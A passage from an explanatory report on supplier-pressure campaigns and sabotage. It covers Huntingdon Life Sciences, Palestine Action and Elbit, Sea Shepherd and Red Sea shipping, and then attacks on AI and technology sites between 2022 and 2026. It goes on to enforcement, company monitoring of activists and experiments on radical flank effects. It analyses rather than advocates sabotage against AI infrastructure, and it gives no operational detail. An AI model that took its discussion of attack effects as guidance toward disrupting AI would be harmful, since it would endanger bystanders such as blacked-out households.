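yearly cost of the pressure > yearly profit from the target.

Suppose a broker earns £50,000 a year from a laboratory, and the campaign costs it £200,000 a year in security, lost working time and resignations. Dropping the laboratory would save the broker £150,000 a year, even if it thinks the campaigners are wrong. Huntingdon's poor finances gave a bank another reason to leave, since the firm might not repay its loan.

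But Huntingdon found replacements. When no commercial bank would give it an account, the Bank of England did, and the British government provided insurance after Marsh left. Drug companies kept sending it work because regulators expected animal tests before trials in people. Its revenue roughly doubled between 2002 and 2008, and it obtained a New York listing in late 2006. The firm outlasted SHAC, which shut down in 2014, and later operated under the name Envigo.

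Many of the campaigners went to prison. In 2006 an American jury convicted six activists and the organisation SHAC USA under a 1992 law that protected businesses that use animals, and the activists received prison terms of one to six years. In 2009 an English court jailed seven people for four to eleven years for conspiracy to blackmail companies linked to Huntingdon; the jury acquitted an eighth defendant.

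In 2005 Parliament also made it a specific offence in England and Wales to use or threaten certain unlawful acts to make someone end a contract with an animal research organisation. The maximum sentence is five years. The US Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006 had a similar aim.

### Palestine Action and Elbit Systems

Palestine Action, which Huda Ammori co-founded in 2020, relied much more on property damage. Its main target was Elbit's British subsidiary. In *Ammori v SSHD* (2026), a judgment on the group's later ban, the Court of Appeal found that the group also targeted banks and other companies that it thought made Elbit's business possible. One of these companies may have yielded to the pressure in 2023. Middle East Monitor's *Recruitment company cuts ties with Israel's largest weapons company, Elbit Systems* (2023) reported that the only recruitment company serving Elbit's British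 branch had dropped it, but the source was Palestine Action itself.

Elbit also lost government work, though the government attributed this to a drive for "sovereignty". In 2022 it lost a £160 million programme to train submarine crews, seven months after the Ministry of Defence selected it. The ministry was also negotiating Elbit's departure from a £123 million training project, according to the Morning Star's *Palestine Action's protests cost Israeli arms firm two lucrative contracts with MoD*. An arms-trade expert told the Morning Star, which sympathises with the campaign, that he doubted the sovereignty explanation because many other foreign companies still supplied the armed forces.

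There is weaker evidence that the campaign caused two larger losses for Elbit. The Canary, another sympathetic outlet, linked the campaign to the end of a drone programme worth over £2.1 billion, which the government said it was scrapping as outdated. Elbit had worked on that programme for more than twenty years, so it had presumably received much of the money already. Elbit also failed to win a £2 billion army training contract, which went to a consortium led by Raytheon's British arm, according to RTX's *Omnia Training Selected to Deliver £2bn Army Training Contract* (2026). Yeni Akit's *Savunma sanayi şirketine büyük ders* reports that a defence official considered Raytheon the more suitable bidder.

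The evidence that Palestine Action drove Elbit out of particular sites is stronger. Operating profit at Elite KL, an Elbit subsidiary that the group had targeted, fell by 75% in 2022, which the company attributed mainly to higher security costs. Elbit sold Elite KL in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Israeli arms manufacturer closes UK facility targeted by Palestine Action* (2025). European Jewish Press' *Israeli firm Elbit shutters Bristol site in UK amid repeated harassment* adds that Elite KL's new owners said they would have no association with Elbit, and that Elbit had sold another subsidiary, Ferranti P&C, after 18 months of protests.

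Elbit disputes the reason for another closure, which became public in 2025. Its British subsidiary made an operating loss of £4.7 million in 2024, after a profit of £3.8 million in 2023, which is consistent with the campaign hurting it. But company sources quoted in ynet's *Britain* said work at the site had stopped more than a year earlier for commercial reasons.

Elbit continued to do business with the British armed forces after the sales and the lost contracts. In September 2026 its British subsidiary was still supplying a training system for army exercises (Singsit, 2026, *Elbit Systems UK debuts integrated RSTS in British Army exercise*). In May 2026 the parent company had won a European contract worth about $1.4 billion (Taylor, 2026, *Military modernization programs to be provided to European customer by Elbit Systems*). That contract is worth more than three times the two British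 training contracts from 2022 combined.

Early in 2026, a jury acquitted all six activists tried over a 2024 raid on Elbit of aggravated burglary but could not agree on some other charges, and prosecutors sought a retrial, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. In June a judge jailed four activists over the same raid, during which one of them had fractured a police officer's spine. Their sentences totalled more than 20 years, according to JNS's *UK Supreme Court to reconsider Palestine Action ban* (2026).

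On 3 December another jury convicted eight people of burglary and criminal damage at Instro Precision, an Elbit subsidiary. It also convicted six of them of violent disorder. Prosecutors put the damage at more than £1 million, according to The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company* (2026).

### The ban on Palestine Action

British law counts serious damage to property as terrorism if it is done to advance a political cause and is meant to influence the government or intimidate the public. The home secretary can ban an organisation she believes is involved in terrorism. Belonging to a banned organisation, or inviting support for it, carries up to 14 years in prison.

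In March 2025 officials advised the home secretary, Yvette Cooper, to ban Palestine Action, and told her they knew of no earlier ban based on property damage. They later reported that the group had carried out 158 actions since August 2024, 28 of which caused significant damage. Cooper confirmed her decision on 20 June, hours after activists damaged two aircraft at a Royal Air Force base, and the ban took effect on 5 July.

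In February 2026, three High Court judges ruled in *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) that the ban was unlawful. They found that very few of the group's actions amounted to terrorism, that ordinary criminal law could deal with those, and that the ban interfered too much with lawful speech and protest. They also held that Cooper had broken her own policy by counting the extra powers a ban would give the police as a reason for it. However, they held that the group promoted its cause through crime and did not practise civil disobedience. The ban stayed in force while the government appealed.

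Five Court of Appeal judges reversed the decision on 15 June. They thought the High Court should have considered all the group's activities and deferred more to Cooper's assessment of future risk, since the attacks were getting worse. They accepted that the ban would discourage some people from lawful protest but judged it proportionate. They also counted the group's pressure on suppliers against it, holding that its campaign was "designed to intimidate the persons and businesses targeted to end their relationships with Elbit".

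The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal on 4 and 5 November. Her lawyer argued that officials had classed only three of 385 actions over five years as terrorism. The government's lawyer replied that serious property damage could be terrorism without violence or intent to endanger life, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). The court had still not ruled when the Instro Precision jury gave its verdicts on 3 December.

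Two Jewish organisations intervened on the government's side. They said in a submission quoted in Jewish News' *JLC and CST permitted to intervene in Palestine Action Supreme Court appeal* that Palestine Action had moved from targeting Elbit to targeting its landlords, insurers and bankers, and then Jewish charities and businesses. The Jewish Bloc, which campaigns for Palestinian rights, told the court that this misrepresented the evidence. Whoever is right, campaigns against suppliers tend to reach people further and further from the original target, because each supplier has suppliers and customers of its own.

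The ban has also affected thousands of people who damaged nothing. Police made more than 3,600 arrests linked to support for the group in the year to June 2026, over a third of all British terrorism arrests since the September 11 attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (2026). Many of those arrested had only held up signs. Prosecutors had charged more than 700 people by mid-June, but none had been convicted because the courts were waiting for the appeal, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.K.’s ban on Palestine Action under terror legislation was lawful* (2026) reported.

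Attacks on Elbit's suppliers did not entirely stop after the United States designated Palestine Action a terrorist organisation in August 2026. In November, a new group called People Against Genocide claimed to have damaged equipment at a company that it said supplied Elbit, according to UA.News' *Palestine Action challenges ban in UK Supreme Court*.

### Sea Shepherd and whaling

In 1986, activists from Sea Shepherd, an ocean conservation group that Paul Watson founded in 1977, sank two of Iceland's four whaling ships in harbour. Iceland kept whaling with the other two until 1989, then stopped for more than a decade.

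A lawful boycott probably did more than the sinkings to bring that about. Greenpeace and other groups persuaded supermarkets and restaurant chains in West Germany and the United States to stop buying Icelandic fish. The buyers could get fish elsewhere, but Iceland depended on fish for most of its export income.

In its longest campaign, Sea Shepherd used ships to obstruct Japan's Antarctic whaling fleet in most seasons between 2005 and 2017. Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales a season under what it called a research programme. In 2010–11 the fleet went home early after killing only 170, and the government blamed Sea Shepherd. In 2012–13 the fleet killed 103. The whalers worked for only a few months a year, so unlike a factory with spare capacity, they could not make up lost days later. Weak demand for whale meat may also have made the government less determined to reach its target.

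The campaign did not end the hunt. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the programme was not for scientific research, and Japan stopped for one season. It then returned with an annual target of 333 whales, which it met every season, even though Sea Shepherd's ships followed the fleet in the first two seasons. Sea Shepherd gave up the pursuit in 2017, saying it could not compete with Japan's military surveillance. Japan left the Antarctic in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

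In 2013 an American appeals court called Sea Shepherd's conduct piracy, and two years later the group's American branch agreed to pay the whalers $2.55 million for breaching a court order to keep away from their ships.

### How trade adapted to the Red Sea attacks

Between November 2023 and late 2025, the Houthis attacked more than 100 merchant ships, sinking four and killing at least nine sailors. They said they were acting in support of Palestinians in Gaza. Because the Houthis are an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, their attacks show how trade adapts to a much greater disruption than a protest group's, but not what such a group could do.

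Most large container lines began sailing around southern Africa instead of through the Suez Canal, which added roughly ten days to a voyage between Asia and northern Europe. A longer route delays regular deliveries only once. Suppose a ship leaves every week and the voyage grows from 30 days to 40. Customers wait ten extra days for the next ship and then receive one a week as before. But each round trip now takes 20 days longer, so the shipping company needs about

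20 / 7 ≈ 3

more ships to keep up weekly departures. Companies could find the extra ships because they had ordered a great many during the pandemic boom.

The extra ships and fuel added to shipping costs. Drewry, a shipping consultancy, found that the average price of moving a 40-foot container on the world's main routes rose from about $1,400 in late November 2023 to more than $5,900 in July 2024. Congested ports and importers who ordered early also contributed to that peak. Even so, total container trade volume grew in 2024, and the shipping company Maersk made a larger operating profit than in 2023.

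Many of the losses fell on people with no part in the war in Gaza. Egypt's income from the Suez Canal fell from $10.3 billion in 2023 to $4.0 billion in 2024. The Houthis held the 25 crew members of one captured ship for 14 months, though most of them came from the Philippines and other countries outside the conflict. Israel's Red Sea port lost nearly all its business, but most Israeli trade continued because it goes through the Mediterranean.

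Some manufacturers ran short of parts while deliveries adjusted. Early in 2024, Tesla stopped most production at its German factory for two weeks, and Volvo paused production at a Belgian factory for three days. AI chip sales show no comparable effect. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $47.5 billion in the financial year ending January 2024 to $115.2 billion the following year, although the attacks continued through most of it. Growth that fast could hide a delay of a few days, but not a serious loss of supply. Nvidia's customers were short of chips throughout because demand exceeded manufacturing capacity.

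### Could AI chip suppliers afford to drop their customers?

Pressure on suppliers can stop a company only if a supplier loses little by leaving and the company cannot replace it. Few suppliers meet both conditions. Huntingdon's insurance broker could leave easily because Huntingdon was one small client among thousands, but the government could step in because the service was a standard one. A supplier that nobody can replace usually earns a great deal from its customer, which gives it a strong reason to stay.

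TSMC is an extreme case of a supplier with reason to stay. It said that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue of about $122 billion. If the share was 18% and these chips earned TSMC's average gross margin of about 60%, they contributed

$122 billion × 0.18 × 0.60 ≈ $13 billion

before research, administration and tax. Pressure that cost TSMC $100 million a year would be hundreds of times more expensive than what drove off Huntingdon's broker in the example above, but it would consume less than 1% of that profit. TSMC would do far better to spend another $100 million on security than to give up the customers.

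Other chip companies have been moving towards AI customers, as Micron did when it stopped selling memory to consumers. If a company stopped supplying its AI customers, its competitors would supply them instead, and its shareholders would probably replace the managers who made that decision.

Some businesses that serve the AI industry earn little from it and could leave as easily as Huntingdon's suppliers did. But AI companies could offer replacements far more than Huntingdon could, and the governments now subsidising chip production would have at least as much reason to help as Britain had in 2001. Losing these businesses might cause some expense and inconvenience without reducing the number of chips.

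Lawful campaigns face the same problem when they ask a supplier to give up its best customers voluntarily. PauseAI's Amsterdam demonstration faced it because ASML's customers are chipmakers whose earnings from AI are growing. By contrast, ASML has to follow the Dutch export rules that keep its best machines out of China.

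## What followed the recent attacks on AI and technology sites?

No attack on an AI or technology site between 2022 and 2026 appears to have delayed AI. The most damaging ones left tens of thousands of households without electricity. Governments opened terrorism investigations and tightened rules for infrastructure, and at least one AI company sought more staff to track threats, including activism. Most of the attackers who explained themselves objected to capitalism, weapons or environmental damage, and had no known connection to the AI slowdown movement.

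| Incident | Stated or alleged reason | Known effect on AI or chips | Harm to others | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's German factory, March 2024 | Harm to workers and the environment | None, since the factory makes cars | Nearby homes lost power | Terrorism investigation, no known convictions |
| Berlin power cut, September 2025 | Opposition to technology and arms companies | None reported | About 50,000 households lost power | Four suspects under investigation a year later |
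| Berlin power cut, January 2026 | Fossil fuels and the energy use of AI | None reported | About 45,000 households lost power | Suspects reportedly identified in July |
| Indianapolis councilman's home, April 2026 | Opposition to data centres, according to a note | None | Gunfire into a family home | Nothing proved in court by mid-2026 |
| Sam Altman's home, April 2026 | Fear of human extinction (alleged) | None | No injuries | One man accused |
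| AI institute in Montreal, September 2026 | Opposition to data centres, according to graffiti | None reported | Broken windows | One woman questioned and released |
| Berlin power cut, October 2026 | Opposition to products with military uses | None reported | 19 businesses needed emergency power | Police investigating a previously unknown group |
| Microsoft site in Amsterdam, November 2026 | Opposition to big technology companies | Building work reportedly stopped | Clashes with police | 218 people arrested and released |

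### Stoppages at factories

In March 2024 an attack on the electricity supply stopped Tesla's car factory near Berlin for about a week. A far-left group called Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed responsibility and accused Tesla of exploiting workers and polluting water. Tesla put its loss in the hundreds of millions of euros. But the factory was making roughly 1,000 cars a day, so it built about 7,000 fewer cars, less than 2% of Tesla's worldwide production that quarter. Two months later the local council approved a plan to expand the site.

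The case closest to chip production dates from April 2022, when suspected sabotage cut power to French sites of STMicroelectronics and Soitec. STMicroelectronics makes chips mainly for cars, phones and industrial equipment, Soitec makes specialised wafers, and neither makes AI accelerators. Their production resumed fairly quickly, as it usually has after accidental power cuts of similar length.

Lubrano describes a more recent case in France, where an anarchist cell allegedly cut power to arms factories in April 2026. That attack had no reported connection with chips either.

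### Blackouts in Berlin

The Volcano Group also claimed an attack on 3 January 2026 that left about 45,000 Berlin households and 2,200 businesses without electricity. According to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*, engineers reconnected roughly 10,000 of the households within a day, but most of the others had to wait until 7 January. The households together therefore lost up to

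10,000 × 1 + 35,000 × 4 = 150,000

household-days of electricity, in the middle of winter. Hospitals and schools could use emergency generators. Mandurino (2026), in *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*, puts the number of people affected at 100,000 and reports that they lost their heating too.

The group said it was attacking "the fossil fuel economy" and "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI. It apologised to poorer residents but had little sympathy for the owners of the area's villas. Five days after the attack, it published a second statement in which it expressed regret for the effect on ordinary Berliners and said it would have chosen a warmer time of year had it known the consequences.

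Nobody has reported that the blackout reduced AI computing or chip production. A local power cut was unlikely to have a noticeable effect, because a data centre with 1,000 accelerators holds 0.005% of the roughly 20 million in the world's data centres and would normally restart when the power returned.

An earlier attack, in September 2025, had a more specific target. It cut power to a Berlin technology park, and an anonymous letter said the attackers were aiming at the park's companies and research institutes in fields such as computing, robotics, space and arms. About 2,000 businesses and 50,000 households lost power. Four people in their late twenties and thirties are suspects, according to dpa-AFX's *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026). Police seized their phones and other belongings in raids. The suspects are challenging the seizures, and no court had ruled on the challenge a year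 after the attack.

The October 2026 attack did much less harm. A group calling itself Kinder des Zorns (Children of Wrath) said it had deliberately cut power to several technology companies, some of whose products have both civilian and military uses. dpa-AFX's *Berlin* (2026) reports that 19 businesses temporarily needed emergency power.

### The Microsoft site in Amsterdam

Activists occupied the building site of a Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam twice in 2026. The Dutch group Geef Tegengas ("push back") carried out the first occupation, in June. Some of those involved also take part in Extinction Rebellion protests, according to *Bouw Amsterdams Microsoft-datacenter verstoord* (Monterie, 2026).

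Hundreds of people entered the site on 6 November. Police said the protesters forced their way in and damaged property, and that some of those arrested had items probably stolen from the site. Hart van Nederland's *Alle 218 aangehouden demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026) reported that all 218 people arrested were free by the end of the following day. They could still be charged, and the data centre company is filing a criminal complaint.

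In a statement quoted in Blik op Nieuws' *Honderden activisten bezetten bouwplaats datacenter Amsterdam*, Geef Tegengas justified the occupation by accusing Microsoft and other large technology companies of contributing to fascism, climate damage and genocide. It also said the data centre would take electricity, water and land that Amsterdam needs for housing. Pro-Palestinian activists joined the protest, according to CNA's *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam*. A spokesman for the group told a local broadcaster that the building would be used only for "AI slop", warfare, surveillance and genocide.

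The group said its occupation had stopped construction, but a stoppage of a day or so would make little difference to a project that takes years. Even cancelling the project would have only a small effect on the industry. Mint's *Microsoft's $1 billion Amsterdam data centre project faces protests* puts the investment at more than $1 billion. CNA cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that companies will spend $5.6 trillion on European data centres between 2026 and 2050, an average of $224 billion a year. A $1 billion project is less than half a percent of that annual average.

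Microsoft said it respected peaceful protest but did not condone unlawful or dangerous acts. The site's developer, Pure Data Centres, offered to talk to local communities. Amsterdam had already imposed a moratorium on new data centres and extensions in 2025 (DutchNews.nl, 2026), so the occupations cannot have caused it. Dutch provinces and municipalities had complained for years about the strain on the electricity network.

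The occupation is hard to classify. Hundreds of people trespassed openly and then faced arrest, which is typical of civil disobedience, but the alleged theft and damage are not. The same two-day campaign also included a march in Dublin and a demonstration outside Poland's parliament.

### Vandalism in Montreal

In September 2026 about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. They also vandalised an AI company's building nearby. One slogan called on people to "burn the data centers". Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*).

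Mila was an odd target for anyone worried about dangerous AI, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause human extinction. The vandals may not have known this, or they may have objected to all AI research.

### The attacks on two homes

On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data centre in his district. Gibson found a note on his doorstep that read "No Data Centers". The note suggests a local grievance, but it does not establish who fired the shots or whether they had another motive.

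Four days later, US prosecutors allege, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Altman was not hurt. Moreno-Gama then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill the people inside. Investigators say he was carrying a list of AI executives, board members and investors, and had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

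Moreno-Gama had reportedly talked in a podcast interview months earlier about "Luigi'ing" chief executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering the head of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare. According to Lubrano, Moreno-Gama's manifesto allegedly said he had to set an example if he was to encourage others to kill. No court had established any of these claims by June 2026.

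### How many of them wanted AI slowed?

Different outcomes would satisfy these groups, which is one way to separate their motives. If an AI company could prove that its next model was safe, and an elected government approved it, PauseAI would have most of what it asks for. The Volcano Group would still object to the model's electricity use, and Geef Tegengas would still object to Microsoft's corporate power and its military customers.

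The Volcano Group's appeal for further sabotage also makes it an unlikely ally of people who want AI slowed for safety reasons, since the appeal's targets included air travel, yachts and golf courses as well as data centres and the chip industry. German authorities think the group is decentralised, so different people may have carried out the attacks it has claimed since 2011.

Moreno-Gama is the clearest exception. If the allegations are true, he shared the AI slowdown movement's central fear but rejected its rules. The movement's main groups condemned the attack. His case supports Nirit Weiss-Blatt's concern that apocalyptic warnings can radicalise people, but one case cannot show how often this happens, since a great many people have heard such warnings and stayed peaceful.

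### What researchers know about anti-technology extremism

Lubrano argues that the attack on Altman's home was a step in a long escalation. He has found a quiet rise in anti-technology extremism over the past 15 years, mainly among anarchists, radical environmentalists and eco-fascists (who combine environmentalism with far-right politics). They believe that technology takes away people's livelihoods, undermines their sense of what it means to be human, and could destroy them altogether.

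AI is a natural target for this ideology because people associate it with all three dangers. It is also a useful symbol, because someone who cannot attack technology in general can attack a data centre or a famous executive and be confident that sympathisers will understand why.

According to Lubrano, anti-technology violence has targeted both infrastructure and individuals for decades. Attacks on well-known people can also spread the ideology. Few anti-technology attacks have killed anyone, which may be why most received little publicity. He expects attacks on both infrastructure and individuals to continue and warns that attention to the Altman case could encourage imitators. Some people online responded to that case by saying such attacks should happen every night.

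Violence may also come from people who have no ideology of this kind. When someone loses a job or a welfare payment because of an automated system, it can be hard to identify who made the decision. Its engineers may never have heard of the person affected, and the manager who bought it may not understand how it works. Some researchers think this lack of accountability could lead angry people to blame whoever is visible, such as a local politician who approved a data centre. The Indianapolis shooting would fit that pattern if the note is genuine, but the theory is mostly based on comparisons with earlier technologies.

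### Investigations and new rules

German federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation three days after the January blackout, and Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner, called the attack terrorism, "not just arson or sabotage". The federal government offered up to €1 million for information. Koch-Klaucke (2026), in *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin*, reported on 16 July that federal police had checked hundreds of tips without a breakthrough. Four days later, Mandurino reported that investigators had apparently identified suspects.

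The four suspects in the 2025 case are accused of a different crime, anti-constitutional sabotage, which carries a maximum sentence of five years under German law. It means deliberately disrupting public services or infrastructure to undermine the state's security or its constitutional principles. Prosecutors therefore have to prove a political purpose as well as the damage, which may be difficult if the suspects deny writing the letter that claimed responsibility.

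Germany has also tightened its rules for companies that provide essential services. Weeks after the blackout, the lower house of parliament passed a law requiring these companies to assess risks, prepare for disruption and report serious incidents. The blackout may have hurried the vote, but the government had been working on the law for years because a 2022 European directive required one.

Berlin's senator for energy, Franziska Giffey, also wanted to restrict public information. She told reporters that the attackers had probably used data from the internet, and that politicians would have to put security before transparency. The Volcano Group denied relying on published information. Whether or not the attackers used such data, restricting it would make it harder for residents, journalists and builders to check what network companies are doing and to plan their own projects.

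Some US organisations want the federal government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. One of them is Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for AI regulation. The journalist Daniel Boguslaw argues in an investigation for The American Prospect that the designation would give AI companies more access to government intelligence and more influence over whom the authorities regard as a threat. He fears that officials would then treat lawful opponents of data centres as extremists.

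The designation would not itself make protest a crime. But since 2017, more than a dozen US states have raised the penalties for trespassing on or damaging infrastructure such as pipelines, and legislators could extend similar laws to data centres. The effect on protesters would depend mainly on whether those laws covered peaceful trespass as well as serious damage.

### Company security and the monitoring of activists

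Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirms in its job advertisements that it monitors activism. Its advertisement for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, with a salary of $220,000 to $275,000, asks for someone to "identify, assess, and track global threats", including activism, terrorism, crime and geopolitical instability. Another describes a specialist who would search social media and the dark web for threats to the company's people and property.

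The advertisements do not define threatening activism. Their wording would cover finding out whether a march will block a street that staff use, which a company could reasonably want to know, but it would also cover keeping files on people who have only criticised the company.

Boguslaw found a 2025 podcast interview in which an Anthropic security manager said that an outside monitoring service had given the company an hour's warning that a protest would start early. Staff then moved executives to avoid it. The company was already monitoring protests before the attacks of April 2026, though the attacks may have led it to do more.

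Boguslaw calls Anthropic's approach "pre-crime", a science fiction term for punishing people before they have done anything. Anthropic did not answer his questions, but it told The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that it follows "concerning behavior over time" to notice escalation early. The Journal reported that the company was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to police.

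In one case, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights". The company reported the threat to the police but would not show them the messages, according to Boguslaw. The man later said he had been joking, and police did not arrest him. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, understood why a company would report such a threat, since it could be liable if it kept quiet and someone died. But he thought growing public hostility would push AI companies to report people the police should not target, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*.

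Mistakes of this kind are very hard to avoid because attackers are so rare. Suppose 100,000 people post angry messages about an AI company and five of them are planning violence. A monitoring system flags 90% of the five, and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. The share of flagged people who are really dangerous is

4.5 / (4.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.4%.

Fewer than one in 200 of the people flagged would be planning an attack, even though the system is far more accurate than any real one is likely to be. The false alarms may do little harm if an analyst reads a few more posts and closes the file, but they matter a great deal if the company passes every name to the police.

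### Would firmer enforcement reduce the violence?

One argument for firmer enforcement is that the attacks harm people who had no part in decisions about AI, such as the tens of thousands of Berliners who lost electricity in January. The attacks have also been hard to solve. The Volcano Group had been active for almost 15 years by the time of the blackout, but German police had not publicly identified or arrested anyone for its attacks, according to Computer Weekly. An attacker who expects to avoid arrest has less reason to stop, and each unsolved attack may encourage someone else to try.

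Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. That favours funding detectives before lengthening prison terms, and following up explicit threats. If the reports about Moreno-Gama's podcast interview are correct, he spoke publicly, months before the attack, about killing executives.

Lubrano agrees that governments should dismantle violent networks, protect likely human targets and make infrastructure better able to recover. But he also warns about what happens to peaceful critics, who include most opponents of data centres and most people who worry about job losses or extinction. He argues that governments and companies should talk to them, partly because people harmed by a technology deserve a say in its development.

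He also thinks treating these people as a security threat could cause more violence. Extremists tell potential recruits that the authorities will never listen to lawful complaints, and a heavy-handed response makes that claim more believable. Historically, political violence has become more likely when people have suffered a real harm and think they have no lawful way to remedy it. Surveillance of peaceful groups could also make their members less willing to report someone dangerous to the police. Stop AI said it made such a report in 2025.

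These two positions are compatible when the police pursue people who have damaged property or threatened to kill someone, but they conflict when enforcement extends to supporters and critics, as it did after Britain banned Palestine Action.

Nobody yet knows how often such measures prevent attacks and how often they provoke them. Lubrano notes that researchers have no comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks and have often misclassified the known ones. Many have classified Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", as an environmentalist, though he waged a bombing campaign against modern technology from 1978 until his arrest in 1996.

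## Does property destruction win or lose public support?

Property destruction usually reduces public support for the people who do it, and in some studies for their cause too. A radical wing can make moderate groups slightly more popular, but an experiment with 8,001 French people that tested infrastructure damage on its own found no such benefit. Most other studies combine sabotage with roadblocks or attacks on people, so they are weaker evidence about sabotage than they appear.

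### Two ways a radical wing can matter

The radical flank effect is how a movement's radical wing changes support for its moderate wing. It can be positive or negative. Someone who hears about arson may decide that a group that only marches is reasonable by comparison, or that the whole movement is dangerous. Psychologists call the first reaction a contrast effect and the second assimilation.

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" after studying the American civil rights movement. Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine that favours disruptive protest, cites his study of donations to seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 as evidence that radical action helped the moderate ones. But much else changed in those years, including the law and television coverage. Causation can also run the other way, since a group may turn radical because a moderate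 rival is getting all the attention.

The overall effect depends on how many people tell the groups apart. Suppose news of sabotage makes people who distinguish between the groups 4 points warmer towards the moderates on a 100-point scale, and makes everyone else 12 points cooler. If a share *q* of the public lumps the groups together, the average change is

4 × (1 − *q*) − 12 × *q* = 4 − 16*q*.

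The moderates lose support once *q* passes 25%. The 12 is invented, but the 4 is close to a gain that researchers have measured.

### Experiments on extreme tactics

In most experiments on this question, researchers randomly assign participants to read different accounts of a protest, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in answers between the groups probably comes from the accounts.

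Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), on causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. Participants identified less with protesters who used extreme tactics, and so supported them less. An earlier version, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, counts inflammatory rhetoric, blocking traffic and damaging property as extreme.

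In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) studied how one group's radical tactics affect support for a moderate group with the same cause. They told 2,772 people about two groups. The first used either moderate or radical tactics, and the second was always moderate. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group blocked traffic, threw blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

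Two other projects concern climate protest. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies in which Nylund and colleagues had 178 Australian students and 511 British adults read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, describes the French experiment, in which each member of a representative sample read about one of four protests or none.

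| Experiments | Acts described | Support for the group | Support for the cause | Support for moderates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Mainly blocked roads and vandalism | Fell | Fell in five of six | — |
| Simpson and colleagues | Blockades, property damage, and threats or attacks | Fell | No change | Rose slightly |
| Nylund and colleagues | Blockade with spray paint | Fell | No change | No loss for the wider movement |
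| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | March, occupation, blocked transport and damaged infrastructure, tested separately | Fell | Fell | No change |

The gain for moderates in the second row is small. In the climate experiment, support for the moderate group averaged 73.15 out of 100 among people who had read about radical tactics and 69.31 among the others. Researchers often divide such a gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary, to get an effect size called Cohen's *d*:

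*d* = (73.15 − 69.31) / 27.8 ≈ 0.14.

The effect was the same size in the animal rights experiment. If you picked one person at random from each group of readers, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference.

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and raised support for the moderates by only 0.24. A radical agenda, by contrast, had little effect on support for the moderates.

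Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes the contrast obvious, and no opponent told them that the groups were really the same. However, the moderates did not condemn the radicals, and doing so might have helped the moderates.

The French experiment is the best evidence on sabotage itself, because one set of participants read only about damaged infrastructure. Support for the protesters, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax all fell in proportion to how extreme the protest was. If the researchers divided the sample equally, each of the five sets had about 1,600 people, and the standard error of a difference between two sets was about

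√(2 / 1,600) ≈ 0.035 standard deviations.

A benefit of 0.14 would be four times that, so it should have shown up in an experiment this large if it existed. The comparison isn't exact, because the French control group read about no protest, while the American one read about a moderate protest.

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues) reports mixed results from two smaller experiments. In the first, 485 people read a fake news article about a British university's plan to cut sustainable catering. In the second, 455 people read one about an American campaign against fracking. A radical flank made the moderates more popular in the first experiment, but in the second its only effect was to make the radicals less popular. People who sympathised with the cause reacted most strongly to the tactics, so a movement's own supporters may not be the most forgiving.

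Still, the public does not condemn every act of damage. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes six activists who occupied the smokestack of a British coal plant in 2007. A jury acquitted them of damaging property after they argued that they had prevented greater harm. Most people, however, see only a headline, without the full explanation that a jury hears.

### Surveys around real protests

Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas licences, blocked London's M25 motorway during a week of protests in November 2022. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in this result, but the study appeared in *Nature Sustainability*.

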